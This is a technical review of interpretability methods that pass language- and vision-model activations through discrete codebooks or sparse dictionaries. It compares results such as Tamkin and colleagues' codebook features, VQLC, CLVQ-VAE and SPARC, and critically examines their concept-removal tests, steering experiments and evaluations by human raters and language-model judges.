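For ordinary text, the group used a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They also used a 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the larger model's results, where lower loss is better.

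| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52 |
| 410M, heads, 8 codes | 2.74 | 46.68 |
| 410M, heads, 64 codes | 2.55 | 48.44 |
| 410M, feedforward blocks, 100 codes | 3.03 | 42.47 |
| 410M, feedforward blocks in 16 pieces, 64 codes each | 2.57 | 48.46 |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75 |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the version that uses 8 codes per head. Its loss is 0.33 higher than that of the model without codebooks, so on (geometric) average it gives the correct token about 72% as much probability. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters, less than half as many as the model without codebooks, does slightly better, even though the codebooks add about 246 million parameters (384 heads, with 10,000 codes available per head and 64 numbers per code).

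Accuracy in this version falls by 3.8 percentage points, which is 7.6% of its original value, so the claim of a loss below 5% holds only in percentage points. Codebooks on the feedforward blocks reduce accuracy more, by 8 points. Splitting each block's output into 16 pieces, as in product quantisation, recovers most of that loss. But the model then represents 1,024 numbers with 16 × 64 = 1,024 codes, so a person trying to read the codes would have as many items to consider as before.

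Adding codebooks hurt the smaller model's performance less than the larger model's. On the children's stories, the smaller model's loss was 1.66 with 8 codes per head, compared with 1.57 when it was trained further without codebooks. With codebooks on its feedforward block instead, using 100 codes, the loss was also 1.57. The smaller model may have been affected less because simple stories need less detail than encyclopedia articles, or because one layer is easier to adapt than 24.

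The lookup also takes time. The 410M model generated text 69% more slowly with codebooks, or 52% more slowly when the lookup used a library for fast similarity search.

#### What the codes respond to

The 410M model has codes for months after a preposition, names that begin with B, years in the 2000s and units of area. The story model has codes for fighting and negative emotions. A code isn't always active on the word a reader would expect. The fighting code may be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, possibly because the model stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention.

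Tamkin and colleagues wrote search patterns for codes that looked interpretable, such as a 2 followed by three digits for years, and checked how precisely each code matched its pattern. On average, the codes were over 30% more precise than the best neurons. They acknowledge that choosing patterns this way may favour the codes. They also report that most codes in the one-layer models were interpretable, but many in larger models were not. The paper gives no count for either, so the share of interpretable codes in the 410M model is unknown.

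### Steering the topic of a text

If a code stands for football, turning it on should make the model write about football. The researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in a passage, assuming these track its topic, and picked out by hand those that also responded to other passages on the same subject. They then turned these codes on at every token during generation, either by replacing only the least similar of the eight active codes in a head or by replacing all eight with copies of the topic code. They used a list of words for each topic to check whether the text mentioned it.

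| Topic | No steering (%) | One code replaced per topic code (%) | All eight replaced in each head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Film | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Song | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The full replacement worked on every topic and changed only 4 to 11 of the 384 heads. One steered passage that began "The war was fought" became an account of a game's release and reviews. On the story model, replacing one code per head was enough. The share of stories that mentioned flowers rose from 0% to 90%, and the other six topics reached between 65% and 100%. The topic often did not appear until many words into the text, at a point where it made sense. *Codebook Features* (2024), the conference version of the paper, adds that the researchers could steer the gender of pronouns.

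The milder version on Wikipedia text is less convincing. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the gains for film and song are at most about one and a half standard errors. The full replacement also puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in training. Eight different codes of length 1, at right angles to one another, add up to a vector of length 2.8, but eight copies of one code add up to a vector of length 8. The full replacement shows that the model can turn the code into text about football, but it is weaker evidence of what the code does at its normal strength, alongside seven others.

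The word lists are also crude. The only word for video games is "game", which would also appear in an article about a football match. The list for princesses includes "king", which would also match "looking" if the search accepts parts of words. That might explain why 40% of unsteered stories already seemed to mention princesses. The group didn't measure writing quality, but they describe the steered stories as often incoherent. They also didn't compare topic codes with randomly chosen codes or with an instruction in the prompt.

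Steering tests a much looser prediction than the swaps in the state machine do. Many kinds of code could make a model mention dragons more often, including one that merely raises the probability of the word "dragon" and one for fairy tales in general. To tell them apart, a researcher would also have to predict and check what the code should leave unchanged.

### Larger models with built-in bottlenecks

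The largest published language model with discrete codebooks of this kind throughout its layers still appears to be the 410-million-parameter model from 2023. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, give a reason why nobody has built a much larger one. Each layer must keep a large list of codes in memory and compare every activation with all of them. In their tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, such lists raised the total to 4.5 billion parameters and made training more than three times slower.

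Their own model, the ParityTransformer, also has 1.3 billion parameters and puts a sparse bottleneck before every feedforward block. It computes each direction from the direction's number instead of storing the whole list. Each coordinate of a direction is assigned some of the number's binary digits, and it gets a minus sign if those digits contain an odd number of 1s and a plus sign otherwise. Direction 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so a coordinate assigned the first and third digits gets a minus sign. These directions are nearly at right angles to one another. The model also searches them in stages, so it compares the activation with only a fraction of them. But each chosen direction keeps a continuous weight, as in a sparse autoencoder, so these are not discrete codes in the sense of Tamkin and colleagues.

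Mack and colleagues trained the model from scratch. To match the loss of an ordinary model, it needed 6.7 times as much text, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about eight times as long. For a smaller version with 203 million parameters, it took about 14 times as long. They also made a comparison that *Codebook Features* lacks, with sparse autoencoders fitted to an ordinary model. Building the bottleneck into the model gave better control in this comparison. On three tasks where researchers already know roughly which parts of a model matter, they had to edit fewer features to change the model's answer, and steering disrupted the text less. However, the features scored lower than those of the sparse autoencoders on a test of how well automatically written descriptions fit them.

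Other designs keep activations sparse without a codebook. *TopK Language Models* (2025) keeps only the largest values in all but the last two layers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does something similar inside the feedforward blocks and reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. If that also held for discrete codes, a better design might reduce the performance loss that Tamkin and colleagues measured, though nobody seems to have tested this.

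Some recent language models contain discrete codebooks, but for a different purpose. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) averages the activations of each group of neighbouring tokens and trains the model to predict the next group's code, to improve its performance. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar model that passes on a weighted mixture of codes and also lets the token activations bypass them. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) gives a language model 10,000 codes to use in place of written reasoning, but the activations between its layers remain continuous.

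Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026), the largest model we found with any built-in interpretable bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) had already added a layer of labelled concepts to Llama3-8B, a model of about the same size, by further training. Steerling-8B had its concept layer from the start of training, which used 1.35 trillion tokens. The layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output, and contains over 33,000 concepts named by an automatic labelling system. Each concept adds separately to the score of every possible next token, so its contribution can be calculated exactly. A residual path carries information that the named concepts don't capture.

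This single layer adds much less overhead than a bottleneck at every layer. It makes up 4% of the parameters, and in comparisons of models with and without it, the overhead didn't grow as the models got larger. Madsen and colleagues also report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concepts can show what the model's final activation contributes to the next token, but the layers before the concept layer are those of an ordinary transformer, so the steps that lead to that activation are as hard to interpret as in any other model.

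*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside evaluation, tested whether setting Steerling-8B's concepts to chosen values could correct its wrong answers. It also tested other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B. The study concludes that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even where the internal representations were nearly perfect. Knowing that a concept affects the output is therefore not enough to know which change would correct it.

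## Fitting a codebook to the activations of a trained model

To fit a codebook to a trained model, researchers run texts through the model, save the activations of one layer, and train a small separate network to rebuild those activations from codes. This leaves the original model unchanged, whereas training a model to compute through codes lowers its accuracy and produces a different model from the one researchers wanted to understand.

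The model never receives the codes fitted to its activations, so even a plausible name for a code is a guess until someone tests whether that code matters to the output.

### From clusters to codes

Clustering can do the same job without a neural network. LACOAT, an earlier method that serves as a baseline for the codebooks below, starts with every activation in its own cluster and merges clusters until 400 remain. This requires comparing every pair of activations, or about 20 billion pairs for 200,000 activations. K-means compares each activation only with the cluster centres. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) found that k-means greatly reduced the computation needed for this kind of analysis without making the concepts worse.

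Vector Quantized Latent Concepts (VQLC), a method by Yu and colleagues, modestly extends k-means. Its encoder applies a linear map to the activation and adds a nonlinear correction that a small network computes from the same activation. VQLC then replaces the sum with the nearest of 400 codes, and a decoder of similar design reconstructs the activation from that code.

After training, the group freezes the encoder and codebook and passes the training texts through once more. The concept vector for code k is the average of the nₖ encoder outputs assigned to it:

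vₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ zᵢ

The code would be a less accurate summary because it is a moving average that still includes outputs from earlier versions of the encoder. With a decay of 0.99, an output from 100 updates ago has more than a third of the weight of a new one. The explanation consists of the concept vector and the words assigned to the code. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, the words assigned to one code for news articles are names of baseball players ("Sheffield", "Ramirez", "Jeter"), and those assigned to another are names of football clubs ("Everton", "Arsenal", "Chelsea").

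With 500,000 activations from Qwen, VQLC used 2.54 GB of memory and took about nine minutes, while k-means used 17.52 GB and took about seven. LACOAT needed 229 GB for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets. VQLC uses so little memory because it reads the data in small batches. K-means can also run in batches, so the saving probably doesn't come from VQLC's encoder and decoder, but Yu and colleagues don't compare VQLC with a batched k-means.

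### Predicting a higher layer

VQLC reconstructs the activations of the same layer it takes as input. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025, revised in September 2026) introduced CLVQ-VAE, which predicts a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. For BERT and RoBERTa, two 12-layer models that the group had trained to classify texts, it predicts layer 12 from layer 8. The residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next, so separate analyses of each layer repeatedly find the same information. The group expects a code that helps predict layer 12 from layer 8 to capture what the two layers share.

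Crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on several layers at once, have a similar aim. *fmxcoders* reports that standard crosscoders largely fail to achieve it, because on average only one or two layers determine whether a feature is active. In CLVQ-VAE, only the lower layer determines which code an activation gets, and the higher layer affects the codes only through training.

The encoder mixes the activation x with a transformed copy of it:

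z = (1 − α)x + α · LN(Wx + b)

Layer normalization (LN) rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. Training sets α, but the group caps it at 0.5 so that at least half of the mixture is the original activation. When they raised the cap to 1 on film reviews, the perplexity of code use fell from 211 to 63, out of a possible 400.

During training, the quantiser finds the five nearest codes and picks one at random, weighted by a soft assignment at temperature 1. The random choice is meant to keep more codes in use, but it raised perplexity only slightly, from 207 when the network always took the nearest code to 211 when it sampled among five.

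The decoder is a six-layer transformer that receives the codes for a text. It can also attend to the encoder's unquantised outputs, so information can reach the prediction without passing through the codes. A low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that the codes hold the content of layer 12. Garg and colleagues also trained a version whose decoder cannot attend to the unquantised outputs.

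### Removing a concept

The main test in both papers is to remove a code's direction from an activation and measure the effect. In the CLVQ-VAE test, the group first traces the model's prediction for a sentence back to its words, finds the most influential word, and looks up that word's code c. They then remove c from the activation x that represents the whole sentence:

x′ = x − [(x · c) / (c · c)] c

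A probe, a small classifier trained on unedited activations from the lower layer, predicts the label from the edited activation, and the score is the drop in the probe's accuracy. The language model itself doesn't process the edited activation, and its predictions can differ a lot from the probe's. On AG News, a set of news items in four topics, the probe for RoBERTa is right 72.8% of the time, while Yu and colleagues report 95.2% for their own fine-tuned RoBERTa.

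The table shows each drop as a percentage of the original accuracy, calculated from the accuracies in the revised paper. The third column shows the drop after removing other codes that were in use, favouring those far from the chosen one. The last column is for a sparse autoencoder that also predicts the higher layer from the lower one.

| Model and texts | Chosen code | Other codes | Ten sparse-autoencoder directions |
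|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.2 | 29.4 | 50.3 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 32.8 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 86.4 | 60.6 | 54.9 |
| BERT, film reviews | 35.6 | 5.9 | 43.5 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 18.0 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| BERT, AG News | 13.0 | 1.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 30.0 | 19.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 30.1 | 21.5 | −1.8 |
| Qwen, AG News | 15.1 | 19.5 | −1.3 |

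Removing a random direction had little effect in most settings, and removing the chosen code had a larger effect than removing other codes in eight of the nine, so the codes pick out directions relevant to the particular sentence. The codes also had a larger effect than the sparse autoencoder in seven settings, but the autoencoder had a larger effect for BERT on film reviews and a much larger one for BERT on AG News.

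#### What a large drop means

The largest drop is on film reviews, where the accuracy of the probe for RoBERTa falls to 5.9%. If the concept had simply been erased, accuracy would be about 50%, because there are only two labels. Accuracy this far below chance means that the probe's predictions still carry information about sentiment, but with the labels reversed.

Projection can cause this reversal. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is the same for all reviews, and the second is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. A favourable review has the activation (2, 1) and the code (1, 1). Removing the code subtracts 1.5 × (1, 1) and leaves (0.5, −0.5), which the probe classifies as unfavourable. If a sparse autoencoder had a direction for sentiment alone, (0, 1), removing that direction would leave (2, 0), and the probe's accuracy would fall to chance.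 Removing the sentiment direction is more precise, but it would lower accuracy less and so look like the worse method.

As in this example, the fitted codes have a lot in common. For RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between codes is 0.75 on film reviews and 0.91 on AG News. On AG News, removing an unrelated code reduces accuracy by 60.6%, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the component the codes share. In *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, a summary for general readers, Garg, Yu and Sajjad take the 93% drop as proof that the removed concept was the main trigger for the model's reasoning. The test can't support that conclusion, because it measures the probe and the removal can reverse a label as well as erase it.

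#### How many directions to remove

The test removes one direction for the codes and ten for the sparse autoencoder. The group chose ten because a sparse autoencoder may spread a concept over several features, so removing only one would be unfair to it. The number of directions matters in some settings. For BERT on film reviews, removing a single sparse-autoencoder direction lowers accuracy by 16.6%, less than half the drop from removing a code. But for BERT on AG News, removing a single direction lowers accuracy by 58.8%, slightly more than removing ten does, so the extra directions don't explain why the sparse autoencoder outperforms the codes there.

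The baseline's design matters even more. The 2025 version of the paper used a smaller sparse autoencoder and removed one decoder direction, which left RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews at 87%. The revision uses a larger autoencoder and removes up to ten encoder directions, which lowers the resulting accuracy to 44%. The group argues that encoder directions are the right choice because they belong to the layer under test. Researchers comparing codes with sparse autoencoders can get very different results depending on which reasonable-looking baseline they choose.

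The 2025 version also tested whether predicting a higher layer helps. Removing the code had a smaller effect in all four comparisons when the codebook rebuilt layer 8 from itself. On toxic comments with RoBERTa, removal left 88.9% accuracy for that codebook and 64.6% for CLVQ-VAE. LACOAT did better than both, lowering accuracy to 56.3%.

#### Without the unquantised path

When the decoder could use only the codes, removing a code had less effect in seven of the nine settings. For BERT, the effect fell from 35.6% to 8.3% on film reviews, from 18.0% to 2.7% on toxic comments and from 13.0% to 0.2% on AG News. The codes also became more alike in eight settings.

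Both exceptions were with RoBERTa. The drop grew from 32.8% to 43.5% on toxic comments and barely changed on film reviews. Garg and colleagues conclude that access to the unquantised outputs generally helps the codebook learn distinct concepts that matter to the task. This is probably because the codes can specialise when they don't have to carry every detail. But then the codes describe only part of what the decoder uses to predict the higher layer, and the rest stays continuous and unlabelled.

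#### The model's own confidence

Yu and colleagues use a more direct measure. They remove the concept vector from the last layer's activation and record how much the model's confidence in its prediction changes. Only the output step comes after this layer, so the test shows whether a concept affects the answer but reveals little about how the model reached it. The concept vector is an average of encoder outputs, while the activation hasn't passed through the encoder, so removing one from the other makes sense only if the encoder changes activations very little.

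VQLC had the largest effect in 7 of 12 settings. Its average change was 0.339, compared with 0.333 for LACOAT and 0.308 for k-means. About two-thirds of its lead over k-means comes from BERT on AG News, where k-means did unusually badly. VQLC's advantage is more consistent on Llama-2-7B, another open language model. On toxic comments, for example, the change was 0.123 for VQLC, 0.080 for LACOAT and 0.050 for k-means. On this evidence, VQLC finds directions that affect the output about as well as hierarchical clustering does, and it needs far less computation.

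### Asking language models to judge

A direction can affect the output without making sense to a reader, so both groups also had language models assess the concepts. For CLVQ-VAE, four judges (GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku) received a text, the model's prediction and each method's concept. They rated how well each concept supported the prediction on a scale from 1 to 3.

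Garg and colleagues write that the judges ranked CLVQ-VAE first in 66.7% of comparisons. But their appendix defines this figure as the share of pairwise comparisons in which CLVQ-VAE had a higher mean rating than another method, with each comparison covering one model on one dataset. A method that always came second out of four would also win two-thirds of its comparisons. The judges agreed strongly on toxic comments (0.90, where 1 means identical rankings), but only weakly on film reviews (0.48) and AG News (0.23).

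Yu and colleagues had three judges rank VQLC, k-means and LACOAT from 1 (best) to 3 on 50 texts in each of the 12 settings. VQLC had the best average rank in eight settings. The table shows the other four, with the change in confidence from the removal test.

| Model and texts | Rank: VQLC | Rank: k-means | Rank: LACOAT | Change: VQLC | Change: k-means | Change: LACOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
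| RoBERTa, AG News | 2.20 | 2.01 | 1.77 | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| Llama-2, AG News | 2.08 | 1.19 | 1.91 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Llama-2, film reviews | 2.03 | 2.26 | 1.66 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Llama-2, toxic comments | 1.63 | 2.80 | 1.58 | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |

The judges preferred K-means to VQLC in both AG News settings. For Llama-2, they preferred it to both other methods by a wide margin, although they agreed less there than anywhere else. VQLC's concepts had the largest effect on the model in all four settings where the judges preferred another method, but in only three of the eight where they preferred VQLC.

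This mismatch is unsurprising, because the judges see the text, the prediction and a list of words or sentences, but not the model's activations. They can judge whether a concept would be a good reason for the prediction, but not whether the model used it.

### Predicting the model from a word cloud

Garg and colleagues also tested whether people could use the concepts. They chose 19 sentences from film reviews, with roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each label. For each sentence, they took the code of its most influential word and drew a word cloud of the training words assigned to that code. They did the same with LACOAT's clusters. Fourteen people saw only the clouds and guessed whether the model had predicted a positive or negative review.

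| | LACOAT | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model | 54.1% | 78.2% |
| Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. People using the clusters agreed with one another moderately well but matched the model barely more often than a coin toss would, so some of the clouds must have misled them in the same way. Participants also had to predict the model's output rather than the correct label. The model was wrong about roughly half of the sentences, so concepts that only tracked the correct label would have done poorly.

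The sample is small, though. Each method has 266 guesses, but agreement is so high that most of the 14 guesses about each cloud repeat one another. The number of clouds is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty, and a gap of 24 points amounts to between four and five of the 19 clouds. The 2025 version lists the small sample as a limitation. The revised paper defends it by pointing to the high agreement, but that shows only that people interpret these particular clouds alike.

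A codebook could also do well on this task with just two useful codes, one for words in favourable sentences and one for words in unfavourable ones. People could predict the model's output almost perfectly from their word clouds. The codes would also do well in the removal test, but they wouldn't explain why the model produced that output. CLVQ-VAE's codes aren't that crude. With RoBERTa, an average of 69% of the words assigned to a code come from sentences with its most common label, compared with 50% by chance. But some codes come close to separating words only by sentiment. The word "entertainment" gets one code in a harsh review and another in an enthusiastic one. Of the words assigned to the first code, 91% come from negative sentences, and 97% of those assigned to the second come from positive ones.

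Some of the clouds do suggest a reason. One review praised an actor's "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando, and RoBERTa classified it as negative. The cloud contained "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped", so the model may have treated imitation as a fault. Rewriting the sentence without any mention of imitation would test that explanation, but the paper doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't test whether people would do as well seeing only the most influential word, which would show how much the code adds.

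### Codes and sparse-autoencoder features

The direct comparisons with sparse autoencoders come from the removal tests, because the human study did not include one. Yu and colleagues ran these tests on Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, for which other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders. They call the comparison complementary because the two methods organise information differently. The table shows the change in the model's confidence.

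| Model and texts | VQLC | Words grouped by top feature | Top feature set to zero | Top five set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AG News | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, AG News | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
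| Gemma, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The main text of the paper compares VQLC with the second column, where VQLC always wins. The numbers in that column come from assigning each word to its most active feature and averaging the activations of words assigned to the same feature. This turns the sparse autoencoder into a clustering method, because it discards the feature's own direction, its weight and every other active feature. In the last two columns, which use the features themselves, the sparse autoencoder has the larger effect in two of the six settings, Qwen on toxic comments and Gemma on AG News.

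VQLC still does better in most of the table, but the size of the effect also depends on how much of the activation each method removes. An average of many activations includes what those activations share, so projecting it out can remove a large part of the vector, while setting one feature to zero removes only that feature's contribution. Neither VQLC's tests nor CLVQ-VAE's hold the amount removed constant, so they can't show which method finds the more accurate concepts.

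The clearest advantage of the codes is that there are few of them. On AG News, VQLC used 399 concepts for Qwen, whereas grouping by top feature gave 1,834. For BERT, CLVQ-VAE has 400 codes, compared with 24,576 features in the sparse autoencoder. One person could read 400 word lists, but a shorter list is an advantage only if it includes what the reader needs.

### One category for each word

Garg and colleagues also argue for codes more generally. They say that people reason in categories, while a sparse autoencoder's continuous weights have no clear boundaries, so researchers have to choose arbitrary cut-offs for when a feature counts as present. A sparse autoencoder can also split one idea into an unknown number of features. Their example is praise divided into separate features for "great", "awesome" and "superb", which researchers then have to recombine by hand. A codebook instead assigns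 a single code to each word.

Their human study can't support this argument, because LACOAT's clusters are also discrete. People did badly with one set of categories and well with another. This shows that the choice of categories matters, but it doesn't show that categories are better than weights.

A codebook doesn't remove the cut-offs either. Two almost identical activations get different codes if they lie on opposite sides of a cell boundary, and the reader can't see from the codes how close they were. The number of codes is also a choice, and a larger codebook would divide praise more finely. Yu and colleagues tried 200, 400 and 800 codes with RoBERTa on AG News, and the removal test showed changes in confidence of 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712, so it gives little guidance on how many codes to use.

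The more serious objection is that one code cannot express several independent properties. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a VQ-VAE as a sparse autoencoder in which only one feature can be active at a time, with only one possible value. Suppose an activation records nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether a word is a name, whether it is plural, and whether the sentence is negated. These properties have 512 combinations, too many for a codebook of 400 codes to give each its own code, while a sparse autoencoder needs only nine directions, one for each property.

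Some properties are present nearly all the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied sparse-autoencoder features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, some on more than 50%, and concluded that they reflect real computations. Some of them track a token's position in the text. A codebook with one code per word can represent such a property only by splitting many of its other codes.

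A fitted codebook also needs several codes to represent different degrees of a property, as built-in codebooks do. CLVQ-VAE has one code for faint praise ("fine", "decent") and another for strong praise ("outstanding", "magnificent"). Readers have to infer from the words themselves that the two codes belong on one scale.

How much these losses matter depends on the question. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a VQ-VAE to reduce a block of activations, covering several layers and tokens, to a single code. This coarse summary, drawn from a finite list, makes it feasible to calculate how much information blocks share. Classifying film reviews also tolerates a loss of detail, since the task may need only one broad category per word. Yu and colleagues studied only classification and leave text generation to future work.

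Using several codes at once would reduce the problem, and Tamkin and colleagues used eight per attention head in their built-in codebooks. Neither VQLC nor CLVQ-VAE does this. Two codebooks of 20 codes each could express 400 combinations, but a person would need to read only 40 word lists. If one codebook recorded the topic and the other the tone, the result would be easier to understand than 400 separate codes, but neither method's training loss would encourage this separation.

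## Reading several models or modalities with one set of concepts

Each fitted codebook has its own numbering, so a person who has read 400 word lists to name BERT's codes has to start again with Qwen. Several recent systems instead learn one numbered list of concepts, called a dictionary, from several models or modalities at once. If entry 279 stands for cats in an image model, a researcher can check whether it also responds to cats in captions.

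These dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, which use continuous weights, so they are not discrete codebooks. Like a shared codebook, though, they use a common index. Each model can have its own vector for entry 279, as in CoDAAR's separate codebooks, and training has to give that entry the same meaning in every model. The dictionaries can also fail in the same ways as a shared codebook, because an entry may respond to only one modality or have unrelated meanings in two.

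### One dictionary for three image models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained a dictionary of 6,144 entries on the activations of DINOv2, of SigLIP, which learned from image–text pairs, and of ViT, which learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, the system picks one model at random, turns its activations into weights on a few entries, and uses those weights to rebuild the activations of all three. All three models must process the same image, which is easy to arrange when no text is involved.

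The group measured how evenly the models use an entry by its firing entropy:

FE = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here M is the number of models and pᵢ is the share of the entry's activations that come from model i. The score is 1 if all three models activate the entry equally often, and log 2/log 3, or about 0.63, if two activate it equally often and the third never does. More than 1,000 entries had the highest score, a second group clustered around 0.6, and few were near zero.

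Models can use an entry equally even if it means something different in each. For example, an entry that responds to 100 image patches of dogs in one model and 100 patches of cars in each of the others would also score 1. Co-firing, a stricter measure, is the share of an entry's activations in one model for which the other two models activate it on the same patch. This share was 50–80% for roughly the 100 most important entries, but overall it was only 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

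Thasarathan and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.63 between how often an entry co-fires and how much it contributes to reconstructing the activations. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities increase when an entry is active more often.

Some entries responded only in DINOv2, including several for converging perspective lines and tilted views. When the group compared the dictionary with sparse autoencoders trained on one model at a time, only 23% (SigLIP) to 38% (ViT) of the entries had a close match. They concluded that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that dictionaries vary between random starts, so two autoencoders trained separately on the same model might also match only partly.

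### How SPARC makes the same entries active

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) added text in *SPARC*, training on 1.7 million photographs, each with a caption, from Open Images, a collection with object labels. A frozen DINOv2 model turns each photograph into 1,024 numbers, and CLIP's frozen image and text encoders turn the photograph and its caption into 768 numbers each.

In SPARC, a linear encoder for each of the three streams scores the same 8,192 entries. SPARC adds the three scores for each entry and selects the 64 entries with the highest totals. Every stream must use those 64 entries, weighted by its own scores, with negative scores set to zero.

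Suppose two streams, an image and a caption, share three entries, and only one entry may be active. The image scores are (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) and the caption scores are (0.1, 0.8, 0.5). If each stream used only its own scores, the image would activate entry 1 and the caption would activate entry 2. Summing the scores gives (1.0, 1.0, 1.1), so both activate entry 3, with a weight of 0.6 for the image and 0.5 for the caption.

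A linear decoder for each stream then rebuilds that stream's activation. The main loss is

L = Σₛ E(xˢ, Dₛ(zˢ)) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ E(xᵗ, Dₜ(zˢ))

where xˢ is the activation in stream s, zˢ holds its weights, Dₛ is its decoder and E is a normalised squared error. The first sum covers ordinary reconstruction. The second, cross-reconstruction, requires DINOv2's decoder, for example, to rebuild the photograph's activation from the caption's weights. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues set λ to 1 and added a small term that revives unused entries.

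SPARC therefore needs paired inputs, both to add the scores and to compute the second sum. It doesn't need concept labels for training.

### How often matched entries agree

To score an entry, the group took the 50 test examples with the highest weights in each stream and counted the object labels of their photographs. They compared two streams' counts, a and b, with a generalised Jaccard similarity:

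J = Σ min(a_c, b_c) / Σ max(a_c, b_c)

where c runs over the labels. If the top examples comprise 40 cats and 10 dogs in one stream and 30 cats and 20 dogs in the other, J is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67.

The table shows this score and the share of entries in use. The last column, from versions trained on MS COCO, gives the percentage of photographs for which CLIP's own caption vector, expressed in dictionary entries, ranked first.

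| Version | Entries active in all three streams (%) | In only one or two (%) | Jaccard similarity | Caption ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 84.4 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 42.1 |
| Joint selection only | 98.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 18.1 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 43.6 | 56.4 | 0.26 | 36.5 |
| Neither | 85.7 | 14.3 | 0.17 | 0.0 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 45.3 | 51.3 | 0.22 | – |

Without either mechanism, nothing links the numbering of the three autoencoders, so 0.17 is roughly the score for chance agreement. The universal sparse autoencoder scores barely higher, but Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues ran that comparison themselves and included text, which the original system did not handle.

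SPARC's average of 0.80 may understate the agreement among entries in use, because 15.6% of all entries are dead in every stream. If the dead entries count as zero, as the size of the reported standard error suggests, the rest average about 0.95.

But joint selection can produce a high score without any shared meaning. Suppose the text encoder gives the cat entry a score of 0.3 for every caption, whether or not it mentions a cat. Then whether the entry is among the 64 depends only on the image streams. A caption's weight is 0.3 when its photograph shows a cat and zero otherwise, so every top caption belongs to a photograph of a cat. The label counts could match closely even though the text encoder can't detect cats. The paper defines the weights through joint selection, and the lack of entries active in only one or two streams suggests that the scoring used it too.

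Joint selection alone reaches a Jaccard similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.26 for cross-reconstruction alone, but it retrieves the right caption half as often. Retrieval is probably the better guide to whether text and images agree when a system encodes them separately. The full system does best on both measures, so joint selection still helps, but by much less than one would expect from the Jaccard scores.

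Agreement between streams also doesn't make an entry easy to name. With SPARC, the most common label applied to an average of 65–70% of an entry's top 50 examples, compared with 47–54% for the universal sparse autoencoder. Alignment made some entries less informative. Predicting each object label from the single best entry gave a loss for captions of 0.565 with SPARC and 0.490 with unlinked autoencoders. Guessing gives 0.693.

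In SPARC, adding models also worsened the fit. The entries explained 69% of the variation in DINOv2's activations with three streams, but only 38% with ten, which included text models trained without images.

### One dictionary inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model processes image patches and words in the same layers, so a single autoencoder can read both. *Line of Sight* (2025) recounts an early example in which an autoencoder trained only on text in Claude had an entry that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in both modalities. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, for most of the ImageNet classes examined in the vision-language model LLaVA, images and text for the same class shared strongly active entries. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

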